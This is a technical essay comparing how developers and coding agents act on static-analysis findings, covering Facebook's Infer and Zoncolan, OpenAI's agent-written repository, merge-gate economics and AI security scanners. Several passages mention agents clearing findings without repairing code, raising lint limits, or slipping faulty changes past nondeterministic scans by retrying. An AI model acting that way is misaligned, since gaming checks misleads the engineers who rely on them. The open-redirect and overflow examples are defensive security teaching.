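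A higher proportion of the findings in old code may also be false. *False positives over time* (Chou, 2005) points out that developers fix the real defects an analyzer reports but tend to leave the false positives in place. False positives therefore make up a growing share of the list with repeated scans, even if the analyzer is no less accurate on new code. This probably explains little of Facebook's first result, since the scans were new and the team had read the findings itself, but it would affect any comparison of an old backlog with new findings.

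Elsewhere, developers have fixed findings in existing code under the right conditions. At Google, they fixed most of the early FindBugs findings that passed a manual review, which also came from nightly scans. More recently, GitHub began offering "security campaigns", in which a security team selects findings in merged code, sets a deadline and appoints a manager to help developers. GitHub's *Found means fixed* reports that, in a sample of early customers, developers fixed 55% of the findings in campaigns and only around 10% of those outside them. The security teams had chosen which findings to include, and GitHub's software suggested repairs for them, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of organization alone. Even so, it suggests that developers don't always ignore lists of old bugs.

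A larger dataset is consistent with Facebook's experience. Semgrep, which makes the analyzer of the same name, examined findings from more than 400 organizations during 2025. Among the 15% with the highest fix rates, developers resolved findings from pull requests in 4.8 days on average, compared with 43 days for findings from full scans. *Code Security Remediation* (Riggs, 2026), an article based on the same data, reports that 63% of the pull-request fixes came on the same day and attributes the difference in speed to context. But these figures also compare new code with old, and they measure how quickly developers fixed bugs rather than how many they fixed. Semgrep also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells pull-request scanning.

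Facebook's comparison therefore can't establish that timing alone raised the fix rate from almost zero to 70%, and other companies shouldn't expect the same numbers. It does show that developers can ignore findings from an analyzer they would find useful in another setting, so a low fix rate on a list doesn't prove that the findings are bad. Which factor raised the fix rate also matters less to a team deciding where to put a checker, because moving it into review brings newer code, a relevant recipient and a colleague's attention along with the better timing.

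### Security findings and the people who read them

A list of findings interrupts a product developer's work, but reviewing one is part of a security engineer's job. Facebook relied on this when it built Zoncolan, a security analyzer for the more than 100 million lines of code behind its website. It can run taint tracking over all of that code, across any number of functions, in under 30 minutes.

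Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019) gives the example of a form for adding a member to a group. The code builds the form's destination address by attaching a username from the visitor's request. An attacker can supply `../../users/delete_user/` as the username, changing the address so that submitting the form deletes an account.

Facebook's security engineers usually first run a new Zoncolan rule on the whole codebase. They can see every finding and filter the list, for instance by the length of the path from source to sink. If a finding is real, the engineer files a task for the product team with advice on the repair. If it is false, the engineer explains why to Zoncolan's developers, who refine the analysis. Facebook considers running the rule on proposed changes only after this testing, and in 2019 about a third of Zoncolan's categories ran on them.

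A finding on a proposed change can then go to either of two readers. If the category is very reliable, Zoncolan comments directly to the author, with an explanation of how an attacker could exploit the problem. Less certain findings go to the security engineer on call, who can block the change and help the author rewrite it. Zoncolan helped find more than 1,100 significant security issues in 2018, divided as follows:

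| Who received the finding | Usual timing | Share of issues |
|---|---|---|
| The code's author, with no security engineer involved | Before merging | 46% |
| The security engineer on call | Before merging | 33% |
| Other security engineers | After merging, often when testing a new rule | 21% |

This arrangement lets Facebook keep a noisy rule without showing its results to every developer. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that people acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's findings (above 80% in one place, close to 80% in another). Those actions include security engineers filing tasks for the product team, so this isn't quite a fix rate. People left about 20% of the findings alone, while Google would disable a default review check if developers rejected about 10% of its findings.

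Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs in Facebook's count, more than either manual security reviews or outside researchers claiming rewards. The count includes only bugs that somebody found. Facebook also knew of about 11 vulnerabilities that Zoncolan had missed despite having a rule for that type of problem. Over six months, the tool caught 211 severe issues in proposed changes and 122 in existing code, even though most of its categories ran only on existing code. Reporting issues in proposed changes seems useful for specialists' findings as well, although Facebook chose categories for it that had already worked well.

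Facebook's figures for Pysa, which uses the same approach on Python code, show more tolerance for noise than an 80% action rate suggests. In the first half of 2020, Pysa reported 330 distinct issues in proposed changes. Security engineers judged 49 of them significant and another 131 real but less serious because of other circumstances. The remaining 150, or 45%, were false positives, more than twice the rate that the Infer team had estimated for its ignored list. Facebook was still satisfied with the result. Pysa found 44% of the security issues that its engineers detected in Instagram's server code during that period.

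Facebook (2021) explains this preference in its introduction to Mariana Trench, a similar tool for Android apps. The company accepts more false positives to find data flows that an attacker could exploit, even if those flows rarely occur in normal use. It still gives its engineers ways to filter the results, and the Pysa article warns that too much noise could make them miss real problems.

Facebook required more certainty for findings that would stop a developer's work. Facebook (2021) reports that by late 2021, Zoncolan blocked developers from committing code that it flagged as insecure with high confidence, while security engineers investigated its less certain findings.

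### What makes noise tolerable

Product developers also put up with more unhelpful findings when the bugs are serious enough. In 2016 Facebook's Android engineers were preparing to let several parts of the News Feed run at once, which risked introducing data races into hundreds of classes. They asked the Infer team for help, and the team changed its plans so that it could deliver a race detector early. Developers fixed only about half of that detector's findings, compared with over 70% for Infer's earlier checks, but they said they valued the reports because data races are hard to track down. They made more than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018.

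Some developers outside Facebook seemed to have reached a similar view. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017) recalls learning as a graduate student that nobody would use an analyzer with a high false positive rate, but had since noticed people on various projects working through many false positives in case some findings were real. The post quotes a description of one extremely expensive tool that missed obvious bugs and flagged harmless code, seemingly at random, but was still considered worthwhile because it found bugs that people overlooked. O'Callahan wasn't sure what had changed, but suggested that developers might now appreciate subtle bugs more. This is a blogger's impression, and the only reader who replied used the phrase "the bane of my existence" for what was probably the same tool.

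A simple calculation shows why no single false positive rate suits every reader. Let $p$ be the probability that a finding is real, $B$ the time saved by catching a real bug, and $C$ the time needed to dismiss a false finding. Reporting the finding saves time on average if

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If catching a bug saves ten hours and dismissing a false finding takes one hour, reporting is worthwhile when at least 9% of findings are real. If dismissal takes three minutes, 0.5% is enough. More serious bugs raise $B$, while a knowledgeable reader or a clearer message lowers $C$. The formula leaves out the damage that repeated false findings do to a reader's trust, so these thresholds are lower than a real team should use.

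Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since applied this reasoning to a different kind of check. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to write tests for risky changes, looking for tests that passed on the old code and failed on the new. Such a failure may reveal a bug or only reflect a change the engineer intended. The team described the change in behavior to engineers, instead of sending them the test, and asked whether it was expected. An engineer can quickly say whether a condition that used to be true should now be false, but may need far longer to judge whether a large data structure should have changed its order. Becker and colleagues therefore argue that a team can tolerate about ten times as many false positives per real bug with the simpler kind of question.

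The team contacted 41 engineers over about six weeks in 2025. Eight confirmed a real bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The other 33 messages, about 80%, were false alarms. Only a small minority of the Microsoft developers in Christakis and Bird's survey would have accepted that rate. Engineers said dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. But team members had reviewed the candidates before sending anything, and each engineer received only one message, too few to make them start ignoring the messages.

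## The case for strict rules and few blocking gates

Google and Facebook limited what their analyzers reported, or timed it carefully, because every finding took up a programmer's time. An agent's time is less scarce, but agents produce more changes than people can review. Lopopolo concludes that a team should enforce many more rules than programmers would put up with, and let very few checks hold up a merge.

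The evidence comes from a product that Lopopolo's team at OpenAI began in an empty repository in late August 2025. The team decided that no person would write any code, so OpenAI's agent Codex wrote everything, including the tests and internal tools. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. But in an April 2026 interview with Latent Space, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo recalls that the first month and a half went ten times slower than working by hand, because Codex still lacked the tools it needed.

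### Rules that run as code

The team first tried to guide Codex with one long instruction file. The file took up space the agent needed for the task and the code, it soon went out of date, and automated checks couldn't easily confirm that it was complete and current. The team cut the file to about 100 lines, mostly pointers to other documents. When a documented rule doesn't work well enough, the team turns it into a check.

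The main rules concern structure. Each area of the product, such as its settings, has six layers that run from data types to the user interface. Dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Features that every area needs, such as login, come in through a single interface. Custom linters and structural tests reject code that breaks these rules. Other rules cover naming, logging and file length.

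Lopopolo says companies usually postpone such a rigid architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. This team had seven, but each directed many agents, whose changes could conflict if they touched the same code. In a 2026 conference talk, Lopopolo said the repository had 750 separate packages.

New rules often come from mistakes. For example, when a network call without a time limit sets off an alarm, Lopopolo asks Codex to add the limit and to state in the team's reliability document that every network call needs one. A lint rule can then enforce this.

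Research on other projects suggests that written instructions alone are unreliable. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined 6,541 agent commits in 268 repositories with instruction files. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others almost never. For ignored instructions, Voria and colleagues suggest clearer wording or another means of enforcement.

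### A lint message written for an agent

Because the team has its own linters, it can write their error messages, and it uses them to explain how to fix the problem. The agent gets the instruction just when it needs it.

Lopopolo's article doesn't reproduce any of these messages, but Birgitta Böckeler's *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) includes several similar ones. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, had agents rebuild an internal web application with almost no written guidance on code quality, relying on feedback from linters and other checks. One of the lint rules concerns `any`, a type in the language TypeScript that turns off the compiler's checks on a value. A function for a shop might use it like this:

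```ts
function total(order: any) {
  return order.price * order.quantity;
}
```

If another part of the program passes in an order without a price, the compiler reports nothing and the customer sees a meaningless total. An ordinary lint message only reports that the code uses `any`. A programmer who knows the project can decide whether the value should have its own type, but an agent may not know what the team prefers.

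Böckeler's replacement message explains that types help prevent errors, especially for key concepts, but that unnecessary types clutter the code. It asks the agent to make a judgment. An order is a key concept in a shop, so here the agent should define an `Order` type. If it decides against a type, the message supplies a comment that suppresses the finding and requires a reason:

```ts
// eslint-disable-next-line @typescript-eslint/no-explicit-any -- (reason)
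```

Böckeler found these exceptions a good place to start a code review.

The same project provides some accidental evidence that the wording of a rule's message matters. For rules that set a limit, such as the maximum length of a file, Böckeler let the agent raise the limit slightly if rewriting the code seemed unnecessary. The agent often did this for only one rule, which limits the number of paths through a function. Böckeler later found that this rule still had its standard message, so nothing had told the agent to raise the limit only as a last resort. This is one engineer's observation, and controlled experiments on how agents repair findings provide a stronger test.

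Lopopolo agrees with the older industrial advice on this point. Google also wanted an easy fix for every compiler check, and it ended the complaints about its `%s` check by rewriting the message.

### What strict rules cost an agent

Google lets a compiler check break a build only for correctness problems and leaves style to code review. Lopopolo's team also enforces matters of taste mechanically. Lopopolo concedes that such rules might feel pedantic to people, but argues that they are more useful with agents because each rule applies to all the code at once.

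*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) measured some of the drawbacks using a tool of the same name, which turns the sentences of an instruction file into executable checks. An agent attempted 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, first with written rules alone and then with the checks and up to five rounds of corrections.

| | Written rules only | With executable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Final code breaks no rules | 67.0% | 88.3% |
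| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 422 seconds |

The checks added about a minute and a half per task, and the agent solved slightly more tasks with them. The 88.3% figure is inflated because Sharma counted violations with the same checks that had given the agent its feedback. When people reviewed a sample of the checks' findings on existing code, they judged about 17% to be wrong. The mechanical checks still did better than a second language model that reviewed the code against the written rules. With that reviewer, only 50.3% of the final code followed all the rules, a lower share than with no reviewer.

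Other research suggests that strict rules can hurt agents' performance much more. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites controlled work in which agents' average test pass rate was 27 percentage points lower when tasks had more structural requirements, such as prescribed layers. This effect may not have shown up in Sharma's tasks because fixing a bug in an established project seldom requires an agent to design anything.

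If a team needs a structural rule, an executable check seems to work better than a written description. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that on complex tasks, a system called CodeSpec reached a pass rate of 71.8% with executable architecture rules, compared with 43.8% for written ones.

Rules can also have side effects. In Böckeler's project, limits on file and function length led to useful simplifications, but also to smaller and smaller interface components that had to pass long lists of values to one another. Each new set of rules produced both important and irrelevant findings, and Böckeler worried that too much feedback could lead an agent to rewrite code needlessly.

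Lopopolo's team ran into this problem with comments from reviewing agents. At first the coding agent acted on every comment, and some changes went back and forth without becoming ready to merge. The team then told the reviewing agents to favor merging and leave out minor points, and allowed the coding agent to postpone or reject their comments. This is close to Google's advice to report few findings, even though no human reads these comments. Lopopolo's case for many rules is therefore strongest for simple, factual checks that are rarely wrong, such as whether one layer imports another.

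### Cleaning up after the merge

Linters miss some problems, and Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones. The team's engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up the results by hand. They then wrote down "golden principles". One is to use shared utility code instead of writing new helper functions, and another is to validate incoming data instead of guessing its structure. Background agents regularly search for code that departs from these principles and open small pull requests to correct it. Lopopolo says that most of these requests take less than a minute to review and can be merged automatically.

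Like Facebook's nightly list, this process looks for problems in merged code, but Lopopolo's engineers receive a finished change instead of a finding to fix. It also reverses Google's practice of removing every old violation before a compiler check can break a build.

GitHub has tried similar agents on its own code. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) describes one that looks for misplaced functions and another that proposes ways to split large files. *GitHub's agents refactor its code. Humans merged 79%* (2026), an article from the software vendor Hyrax, reports that people merged 112 of the first agent's 142 pull requests. The changes were tiny, and a person approved each one. Engineers evidently found most of them acceptable, but the merge rate doesn't show whether the code became easier to maintain.

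The evidence is stronger for the problem than for this solution. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code, reports that the code's structure deteriorated in 77% of runs. Better prompts made the code cleaner at the start but didn't stop the decline.

Cleaning up code also takes more than fixed rules. Böckeler's linters kept code in the right folders, but a language model's review of the whole application found three almost identical files for handling requests. The review also showed why a change to how users chose dates had affected more than 40 files. A rule about imports and file names can't detect either problem.

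### Why the merge gates rarely block

While a pull request waits, other changes may alter the code it depends on, and someone then has to resolve the conflict. This happens more often as more agents work at once. Lopopolo's team therefore keeps its pull requests short-lived and lets few checks block them. When a test fails intermittently, the team often deals with it in a later run instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can review. The article adds that this policy would be irresponsible for a team that produced changes slowly.

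A simple comparison captures the argument. Suppose a gate delays every change at a cost of $W$. A fraction $q$ of changes contain a fault that the gate would catch, and each fault costs $R$ more to correct after the merge than before it. Blocking is worthwhile if

$$qR > W$$

If 5% of changes contain such a fault and a late correction takes an extra 20 minutes, the gate saves an average of one minute per change, which doesn't justify a ten-minute wait. Agents reduce $R$ by repairing faults quickly, and many simultaneous changes increase $W$.

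Lopopolo told Latent Space that Codex still waits for reviewers and for all automated checks to pass before it merges a change. Most human review now happens after the merge, and Lopopolo samples the code to see where the agents are struggling. The product is a desktop application, and a person decides when to prepare a release and approves a test of the finished app before it goes out. Merged mistakes therefore don't reach users immediately, which makes them easier to correct. A website that goes live after every merge would not have this protection.

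Wilson Lin of the coding company Cursor reached a similar conclusion with many more agents. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a system that built an experimental web browser and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. When Lin required every commit to be completely correct, one small error could stop the whole system, because many agents tried to fix it at once and got in each other's way. Lin also removed an agent that checked and combined everyone's work, because hundreds of others were waiting for it. Errors then stayed at what Lin calls a small and constant rate, though the article gives no figure. Lin still recommends a final round of repairs before release, and the browser was never intended for outside use.

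Don Syme of GitHub gives gates a larger role, arguing in Tessl's *Every Repo Is a Software Factory Now* (2026) that no pull request should reach a human reviewer until it has passed automated quality checks. These gates address the same shortage of human attention by protecting reviewers' time.

### When corrections are not cheap

Lopopolo's account gives no defect or vulnerability rates, so it can't show that the merged code was good. Böckeler's *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (2026) notes that the account's measures concern maintainability and finds little in it about whether the product works correctly. Lopopolo describes agents operating the application to confirm their fixes, but doesn't say how often the fixes worked. Böckeler also points out that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code.

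The setting was also favorable, because the team started with an empty repository and built the product around its agents. Lopopolo cautions that agents elsewhere may not complete whole features without similar investment, and doesn't know whether the architecture will stay coherent over several years. Böckeler compares applying such rules to an old codebase with running an analyzer on it for the first time and being overwhelmed by the findings.

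*Why Software Factories Fail* (Horthy, 2026) describes how HumanLayer stopped reading its agents' code in July 2025 and later went back to human review. The agents had eventually hit a problem they couldn't solve, and while users had no service, an engineer had to investigate code that nobody had read for months. Horthy suggests that agents may begin to struggle with a fast-changing repository after three to six months, so Lopopolo's five-month account may have ended too early to show the trouble. Horthy also cites data on 22,000 developers, from the analytics company Faros AI, that link heavy AI use to 242.7% more incidents per pull request. Those figures don't show that AI caused the incidents, and Horthy acknowledges having no proof for the wider claim about code quality.

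A mistake in a live service can do serious damage even if it is easy to fix. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week, including one that stopped customers from paying for about six hours. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior vice president planned further safeguards, including more approvals by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. It is unclear how much AI contributed to the outages. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that, according to Amazon, only one incident directly involved AI tools and faulty AI-written code wasn't the root cause. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that the company also denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed approval for every AI-assisted change.

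For a security bug, $R$ includes everything an attacker does before the correction, and merged problems can remain for a long time. Suppose one change in 5,000 leads to a breach that takes 1,000 hours to deal with. That averages 12 minutes per change, enough to justify the ten-minute gate that wasn't worthwhile for ordinary faults. An agent could repair the SQL injection in the account lookup within minutes, but the repair wouldn't recover data an attacker had already copied. Lopopolo's team uses security-reviewing agents as well as linters, but has not published how many vulnerabilities they catch or miss.

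## The case for validated findings in place of rule reports

Google and Facebook handled doubtful findings by tightening their rules or sending the results to specialists. Codex Security, an agent that OpenAI released as a research preview in March 2026, instead searches the code and tries to prove each vulnerability before anyone has to act on it. According to OpenAI, the hardest vulnerabilities tend to occur where a program has a security check that doesn't work.

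### A check in the wrong place

OpenAI's example is a web application that receives a redirect address, compares it with an allowlist (a pattern that describes the permitted addresses), decodes it and sends the browser there. Suppose a shop at `shop.example` uses this to return customers to the page they were viewing. In Python, the code might read:

```python
target = payload["redirect_url"]
if not re.fullmatch(r"/[a-z0-9%][a-z0-9%/.-]*", target):
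    raise ValueError("not a page on this site")
return redirect(unquote(target))
```

The pattern requires a slash and then a letter, digit or percent sign. `/orders/17` passes and leads to a page in the shop. `//evil.example` fails, as it should, because browsers treat an address that starts with two slashes as a link to another website. The pattern allows percent signs because web addresses can use them to encode other characters, such as `%2f` for a slash.

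An attacker can therefore submit `/%2fevil.example`:

| Step | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check | `/%2fevil.example` | Passes, because a percent sign follows the first slash |
| Decode | `//evil.example` | The address now starts with two slashes |
| Redirect | `//evil.example` | The browser leaves the shop and opens the attacker's site |

This is an open redirect, which attackers use to send people from a trusted site to, for example, a fake login page. The fix is to decode the address before checking it.

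A taint-tracking rule has trouble telling the faulty version from the fixed one. It reports neither if it treats the pattern check as a sanitizer, and both if it doesn't. A more careful rule could catch this bug by marking the address as tainted again after decoding, but other programs alter their input in other ways. OpenAI cites a real case in Express, a web framework for JavaScript, where malformed addresses could get past common allowlists because of a mismatch between encoding and interpretation.

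Some vulnerabilities don't involve a dangerous sink. An online shop might let any customer open any order by changing the number in the URL, or let a customer skip the payment step. An analyzer that looks for paths from sources to sinks would miss both flaws.

### Trying to break the check

Codex Security first builds a threat model of the project, which lists attackers' entry points, sensitive data and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts. The team can edit it. When the agent reaches a security check, it works out what the check is supposed to guarantee and looks for a counterexample. The shop's check should guarantee that every accepted address stays on the site, so a counterexample is any string $s$ for which

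$$\text{accepted}(s) \;\wedge\; \text{host}(\text{decode}(s)) \neq \texttt{shop.example}$$

The agent can find such a string by copying out the few lines that check and decode the address, then writing a "micro-fuzzer", a small test program that runs those lines on many generated inputs. Inputs with encoded slashes would soon expose the shop's mistake.

The agent can also use a constraint solver called z3, which takes a set of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or, if it can, proves that there are none. OpenAI finds this especially useful for integer overflows. Suppose a program needs 8 bytes for each of $n$ records and checks that the total is below 1,000 bytes, using arithmetic that wraps around to zero at $2^{32}$. The solver would look for an $n$ with

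$$n \geq 125 \quad\text{and}\quad 8n \bmod 2^{32} < 1000$$

One answer is $n = 2^{29}$, or about 537 million records, which makes the calculated total zero. The program would accept the request and reserve far too little memory.

Finally, the agent can run and attack the application in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. For the shop, the agent would send the encoded address and confirm that the reply redirects to `evil.example`. OpenAI considers a complete working attack the best proof.

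Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, describe a mistake that running the code would have exposed. They had Claude models review a small application in which one function built an SQL query from a visitor's input and passed it to `dbQuery`. All 25 reviews reported SQL injection, but `dbQuery` only printed the query and returned an empty list, so there was no database to attack.

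A successful attack shows that a bug is real, but an attack can also fail on vulnerable code. The micro-fuzzer may not have tried the right input, the agent may have given the solver the wrong conditions, or the application may not have built properly in the sandbox. An agent that reported only what it could reproduce would leave out some real bugs. OpenAI's *Codex Security* help page says only that the product "attempts to validate" potential vulnerabilities.

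### Three objections to starting from a rule report

A team could also run an analyzer first and have the agent investigate its findings. OpenAI gives three reasons against this. First, the agent may concentrate on the places where the analyzer has already looked and miss other kinds of bug. Second, findings carry assumptions about which inputs and sanitizers to trust, and an agent that starts from them may only confirm or dismiss each one instead of investigating. Third, OpenAI could no longer tell which vulnerabilities the agent had discovered by itself, though this matters much less to a customer who wants the bugs found than to a company trying to improve its agent.

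An experiment by Snyk, which sells a competing analyzer, bears on the first objection. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested security tools on 20 web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities, crediting a tool only if it located a vulnerability to within two lines. Anthropic's Claude Code, running its built-in security review with the model Opus 5, found 80 vulnerabilities when it had to consult Snyk's analyzer and 81 when it worked alone. The analyzer's findings evidently didn't narrow the search much.

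The analyzer's findings didn't help the agent either. Snyk's analyzer found 89 vulnerabilities on its own, including 16 that Opus 5 missed even at a higher effort setting. The agent that received the analyzer's findings reported none of those 16. One likely reason is that Claude Code's review instructions exclude some types of vulnerability and restrict others, including open redirects. When Tal and colleagues combined the analyzer's list with that of the higher-effort agent, the combined list covered 101 of the 108. This suggests running both tools and keeping both lists, which would also satisfy OpenAI's objections. But the comparison rests on single runs about a month apart, and it tested Claude Code rather than Codex Security.

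OpenAI accepts that an analyzer's findings can help an agent with narrow, well-known types of bug, and it still recommends SAST tools, partly to enforce secure coding standards. Analyzers can often find even open redirects, and Snyk's analyzer found all 11 in the benchmark.

### OpenAI's figures and an independent test

When OpenAI launched Codex Security, it reported that false positive rates had fallen by more than 50% across all repositories during the trial period. It also reported that the share of findings with exaggerated severity had fallen by more than 90% and that, in one case, repeated scans of the same code had cut noise by 84%. These are the vendor's own figures, and they compare the product only with its earlier versions. OpenAI gave neither the starting nor the final false positive rate, so a fall by half could mean a drop from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%.

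OpenAI also reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings from more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days. That is about one critical finding in 1,500 commits, which OpenAI presents as a sign of low noise. This rate means few interruptions, but it doesn't show how many findings were real or how many vulnerabilities the scans missed.

The best independent measurement comes from the University of Illinois. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a real vulnerability into Firefox, OpenSSL or one of seven other projects. Agents received each change with the rest of the code, and a finding counted only if it explained the cause of the vulnerability. A language model judged the explanations. The same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the changes directly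 and through Codex Security:

| | Direct review | Codex Security |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 148 (55.8%) | 126 (47.5%) |
| Changes with no finding at all | 41 | 72 |
| Average findings per change | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Average time | 2.7 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Average cost | $0.74 | $3.74 |

Codex Security cost five times as much as direct review and found fewer vulnerabilities, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Direct review found 31 vulnerabilities that Codex Security missed, and in 21 of those cases Codex Security made no report. Missing a few more bugs might be reasonable in return for fewer false positives, but the study didn't measure precision, so we can't tell whether that happened. The study also prohibited long builds and tests, which limited the validation that OpenAI considers most convincing.

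The choice of model made a larger difference. GPT-6 Sol, reviewing directly, found 76.2% of the vulnerabilities at $0.60 per change. Another security tool, Anthropic's Defending Code harness, raised the share of vulnerabilities that Opus 5.5 found from 73.8% to 81.5% on the changes the harness completed, but average findings per change rose from 2.5 to 8.4 and the typical cost rose about tenfold.

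For 68% of the vulnerabilities that agents missed when reviewing directly, the agent had reported something in a file involved in the vulnerability but had given the wrong explanation. A developer who followed such a report might fix the wrong thing. Validation might have exposed the mistake, because the agent would have had to try to trigger the fault it described.

### Language models as filters

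The opposite approach keeps the conventional analyzer and uses a language model to remove its false positives. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a Java program that stores a visitor's input in a table under one key, reads a fixed value from another key, and uses that value in a system command. CodeQL and Semgrep both report command injection because they don't distinguish the two keys. Someone reading the code can see that the input never reaches the command.

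Xiong and Zhang tested this approach on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 of them vulnerable and 1,325 safe. They ran four analyzers with their default rules, and at least one reported a problem in 1,303 of the safe programs, or 98.3%. Agents then received the findings and the code and decided whether each program had a real vulnerability. Xiong and Zhang tried three agent frameworks, each with three models.

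The SWE-agent framework with the Claude Sonnet 4 model performed best, leaving 6.3% of the safe programs flagged. The same model without a framework left 23.0% flagged because it could not look for more evidence. In about half of the cases where only the agent got the right answer, it had opened other files, such as one that set the encryption method. It also evaluated conditions that looked variable but always had the same result.

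Xiong and Zhang then ran the best combination on the vulnerable programs. It completed 1,411 of them and wrongly dismissed 314 of those, or 22.25%. A developer would see about 1,100 real vulnerabilities and only 83 false positives, a precision of around 93%. The developer would have no sign that the filter had discarded the other 314 real vulnerabilities.

The losses depended heavily on the type of vulnerability. The agent dismissed 1.1% of the SQL injections and 2.4% of the command injections, but 77.2% of the weak encryption cases and 84.5% of the weak hashing cases. The agent can trace an injection through the code, whereas weak encryption is more a matter of policy, and the agent sometimes treated such findings as good-practice advice rather than as vulnerabilities.

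For a more realistic test, Xiong and Zhang took 50 CodeQL findings from real Java projects and judged 31 of them false and 19 real. With the framework OpenHands, the three models made very different tradeoffs:

| Model | False positives removed | Real vulnerabilities discarded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

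GPT-5 produced the shortest list and discarded two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. Its totals are lower because it didn't complete every case. The sample is small, one person labeled most of it, and all three models date from 2025. Newer models may filter more accurately, but a team would have to measure both the noise its filter removes and the real vulnerabilities it discards. Xiong and Zhang advise against letting agents suppress findings automatically.

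A filter also can't add anything the analyzer missed. If an analyzer reports a share $r$ of the vulnerabilities and the filter keeps a share $k$ of those, the developer sees a share $r \times k$. An analyzer that catches 60% with a filter that keeps 78% would show the developer about 47% of the vulnerabilities. The shop's redirect would never reach the filter if the analyzer treated the pattern check as sufficient.

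Some designs guard against technical failures. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a filter that keeps every finding in a batch if the model times out or returns an unreadable answer. This prevents a broken connection from hiding a vulnerability, but it doesn't help when the model confidently gives a wrong answer.

### Running on every change

A tool that works well in an occasional audit may be too slow, expensive or unpredictable to run on every change. These averages come from the studies above:

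| Tool | What it examined | Time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk's analyzer | Whole application | 24 seconds | None |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 at medium effort | Whole application | 8 minutes | $4 |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole application | 27 minutes | $37 |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol | One change | 7 minutes | $3.74 |
| SWE-agent filter, Claude Sonnet 4 | Findings on one small program | Not given | $0.15 |

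Conventional analysis isn't always quick. Tang and colleagues recorded Semgrep and CodeQL runs on C and C++ code that took from seconds to nearly an hour. An agent's seven-minute scan fits within the 15 to 20 minutes that Facebook allowed Infer during code review, but it would be far too slow for a check that runs after every line an agent writes.

The cost depends on how many changes a team makes. Lopopolo's team merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, and one Codex Security scan of each would have cost about $5,600, which is little compared with the engineers' salaries. Lin's browser project peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, and at that rate the same scans would cost $3,740 an hour. Running open models on a team's own computers avoids the fee but can be slow. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), three such models took 10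 to 12 hours to scan 224 files and produced many false positives.

Repeatability may be the harder problem for a blocking gate. Snyk's analyzer returned identical findings in three runs on each of the 20 applications. In the earlier Snyk study, Tal and colleagues ran each of five Claude configurations five times on the same code. When a configuration found something that Snyk's analyzer had also reported, it did so in all five runs in 134 of 158 cases. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. Some of the 161 were real, including an SQL injection that the analyzer had missed. That study tested older models on small programs, and neither Snyk study measured how much Codex Security varies between runs.

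An unpredictable gate can stop a developer over a finding that was absent an hour earlier. It can also let an agent get a faulty change through by trying again. If a scan catches a certain bug 80% of the time, a change with that bug has a 20% chance of passing one scan, but a 36% chance of passing at least one of two independent scans. Validation can reduce this problem for bugs the agent has already found. Once the agent has a working attack, the team can save that attack as an ordinary test, which should give the same result on every run.

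Vendors already offer such scans on pull requests. Smith (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*, describes an integration that brings Anthropic's Claude Security into the pull request workflow. GitHub has added an AI scan for languages and files that CodeQL doesn't cover, but its findings are only advisory, according to Smith (2026), in *GitHub Brings AI Security Scanning to Pull Requests CodeQL Can’t Cover*. *How to scan your code with the Codex Security CLI*, a developer's guide, describes a stricter option from OpenAI, a check that teams can install to block a commit by default if the scan finds a high-severity problem or fails to finish. Every commit then has to wait for the scan, so the guide recommends trying the check on one real project before making it a team's default.

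## How agents respond to correct findings

Programmers at Google and Facebook often did not act on correct findings. A coding agent usually does act on them, but it may clear a finding without repairing the code.

### Repairs with and without findings

Wynter tested how well agents use correct findings by planting defects in pull requests on ten open-source projects. Each of the 30 pull requests added a small feature. Twenty-five contained 31 defects in total, and the other 5 were correct. A few defects were visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name. Most broke project-specific rules, for example by printing to the console from service code or adding a command without the required test.

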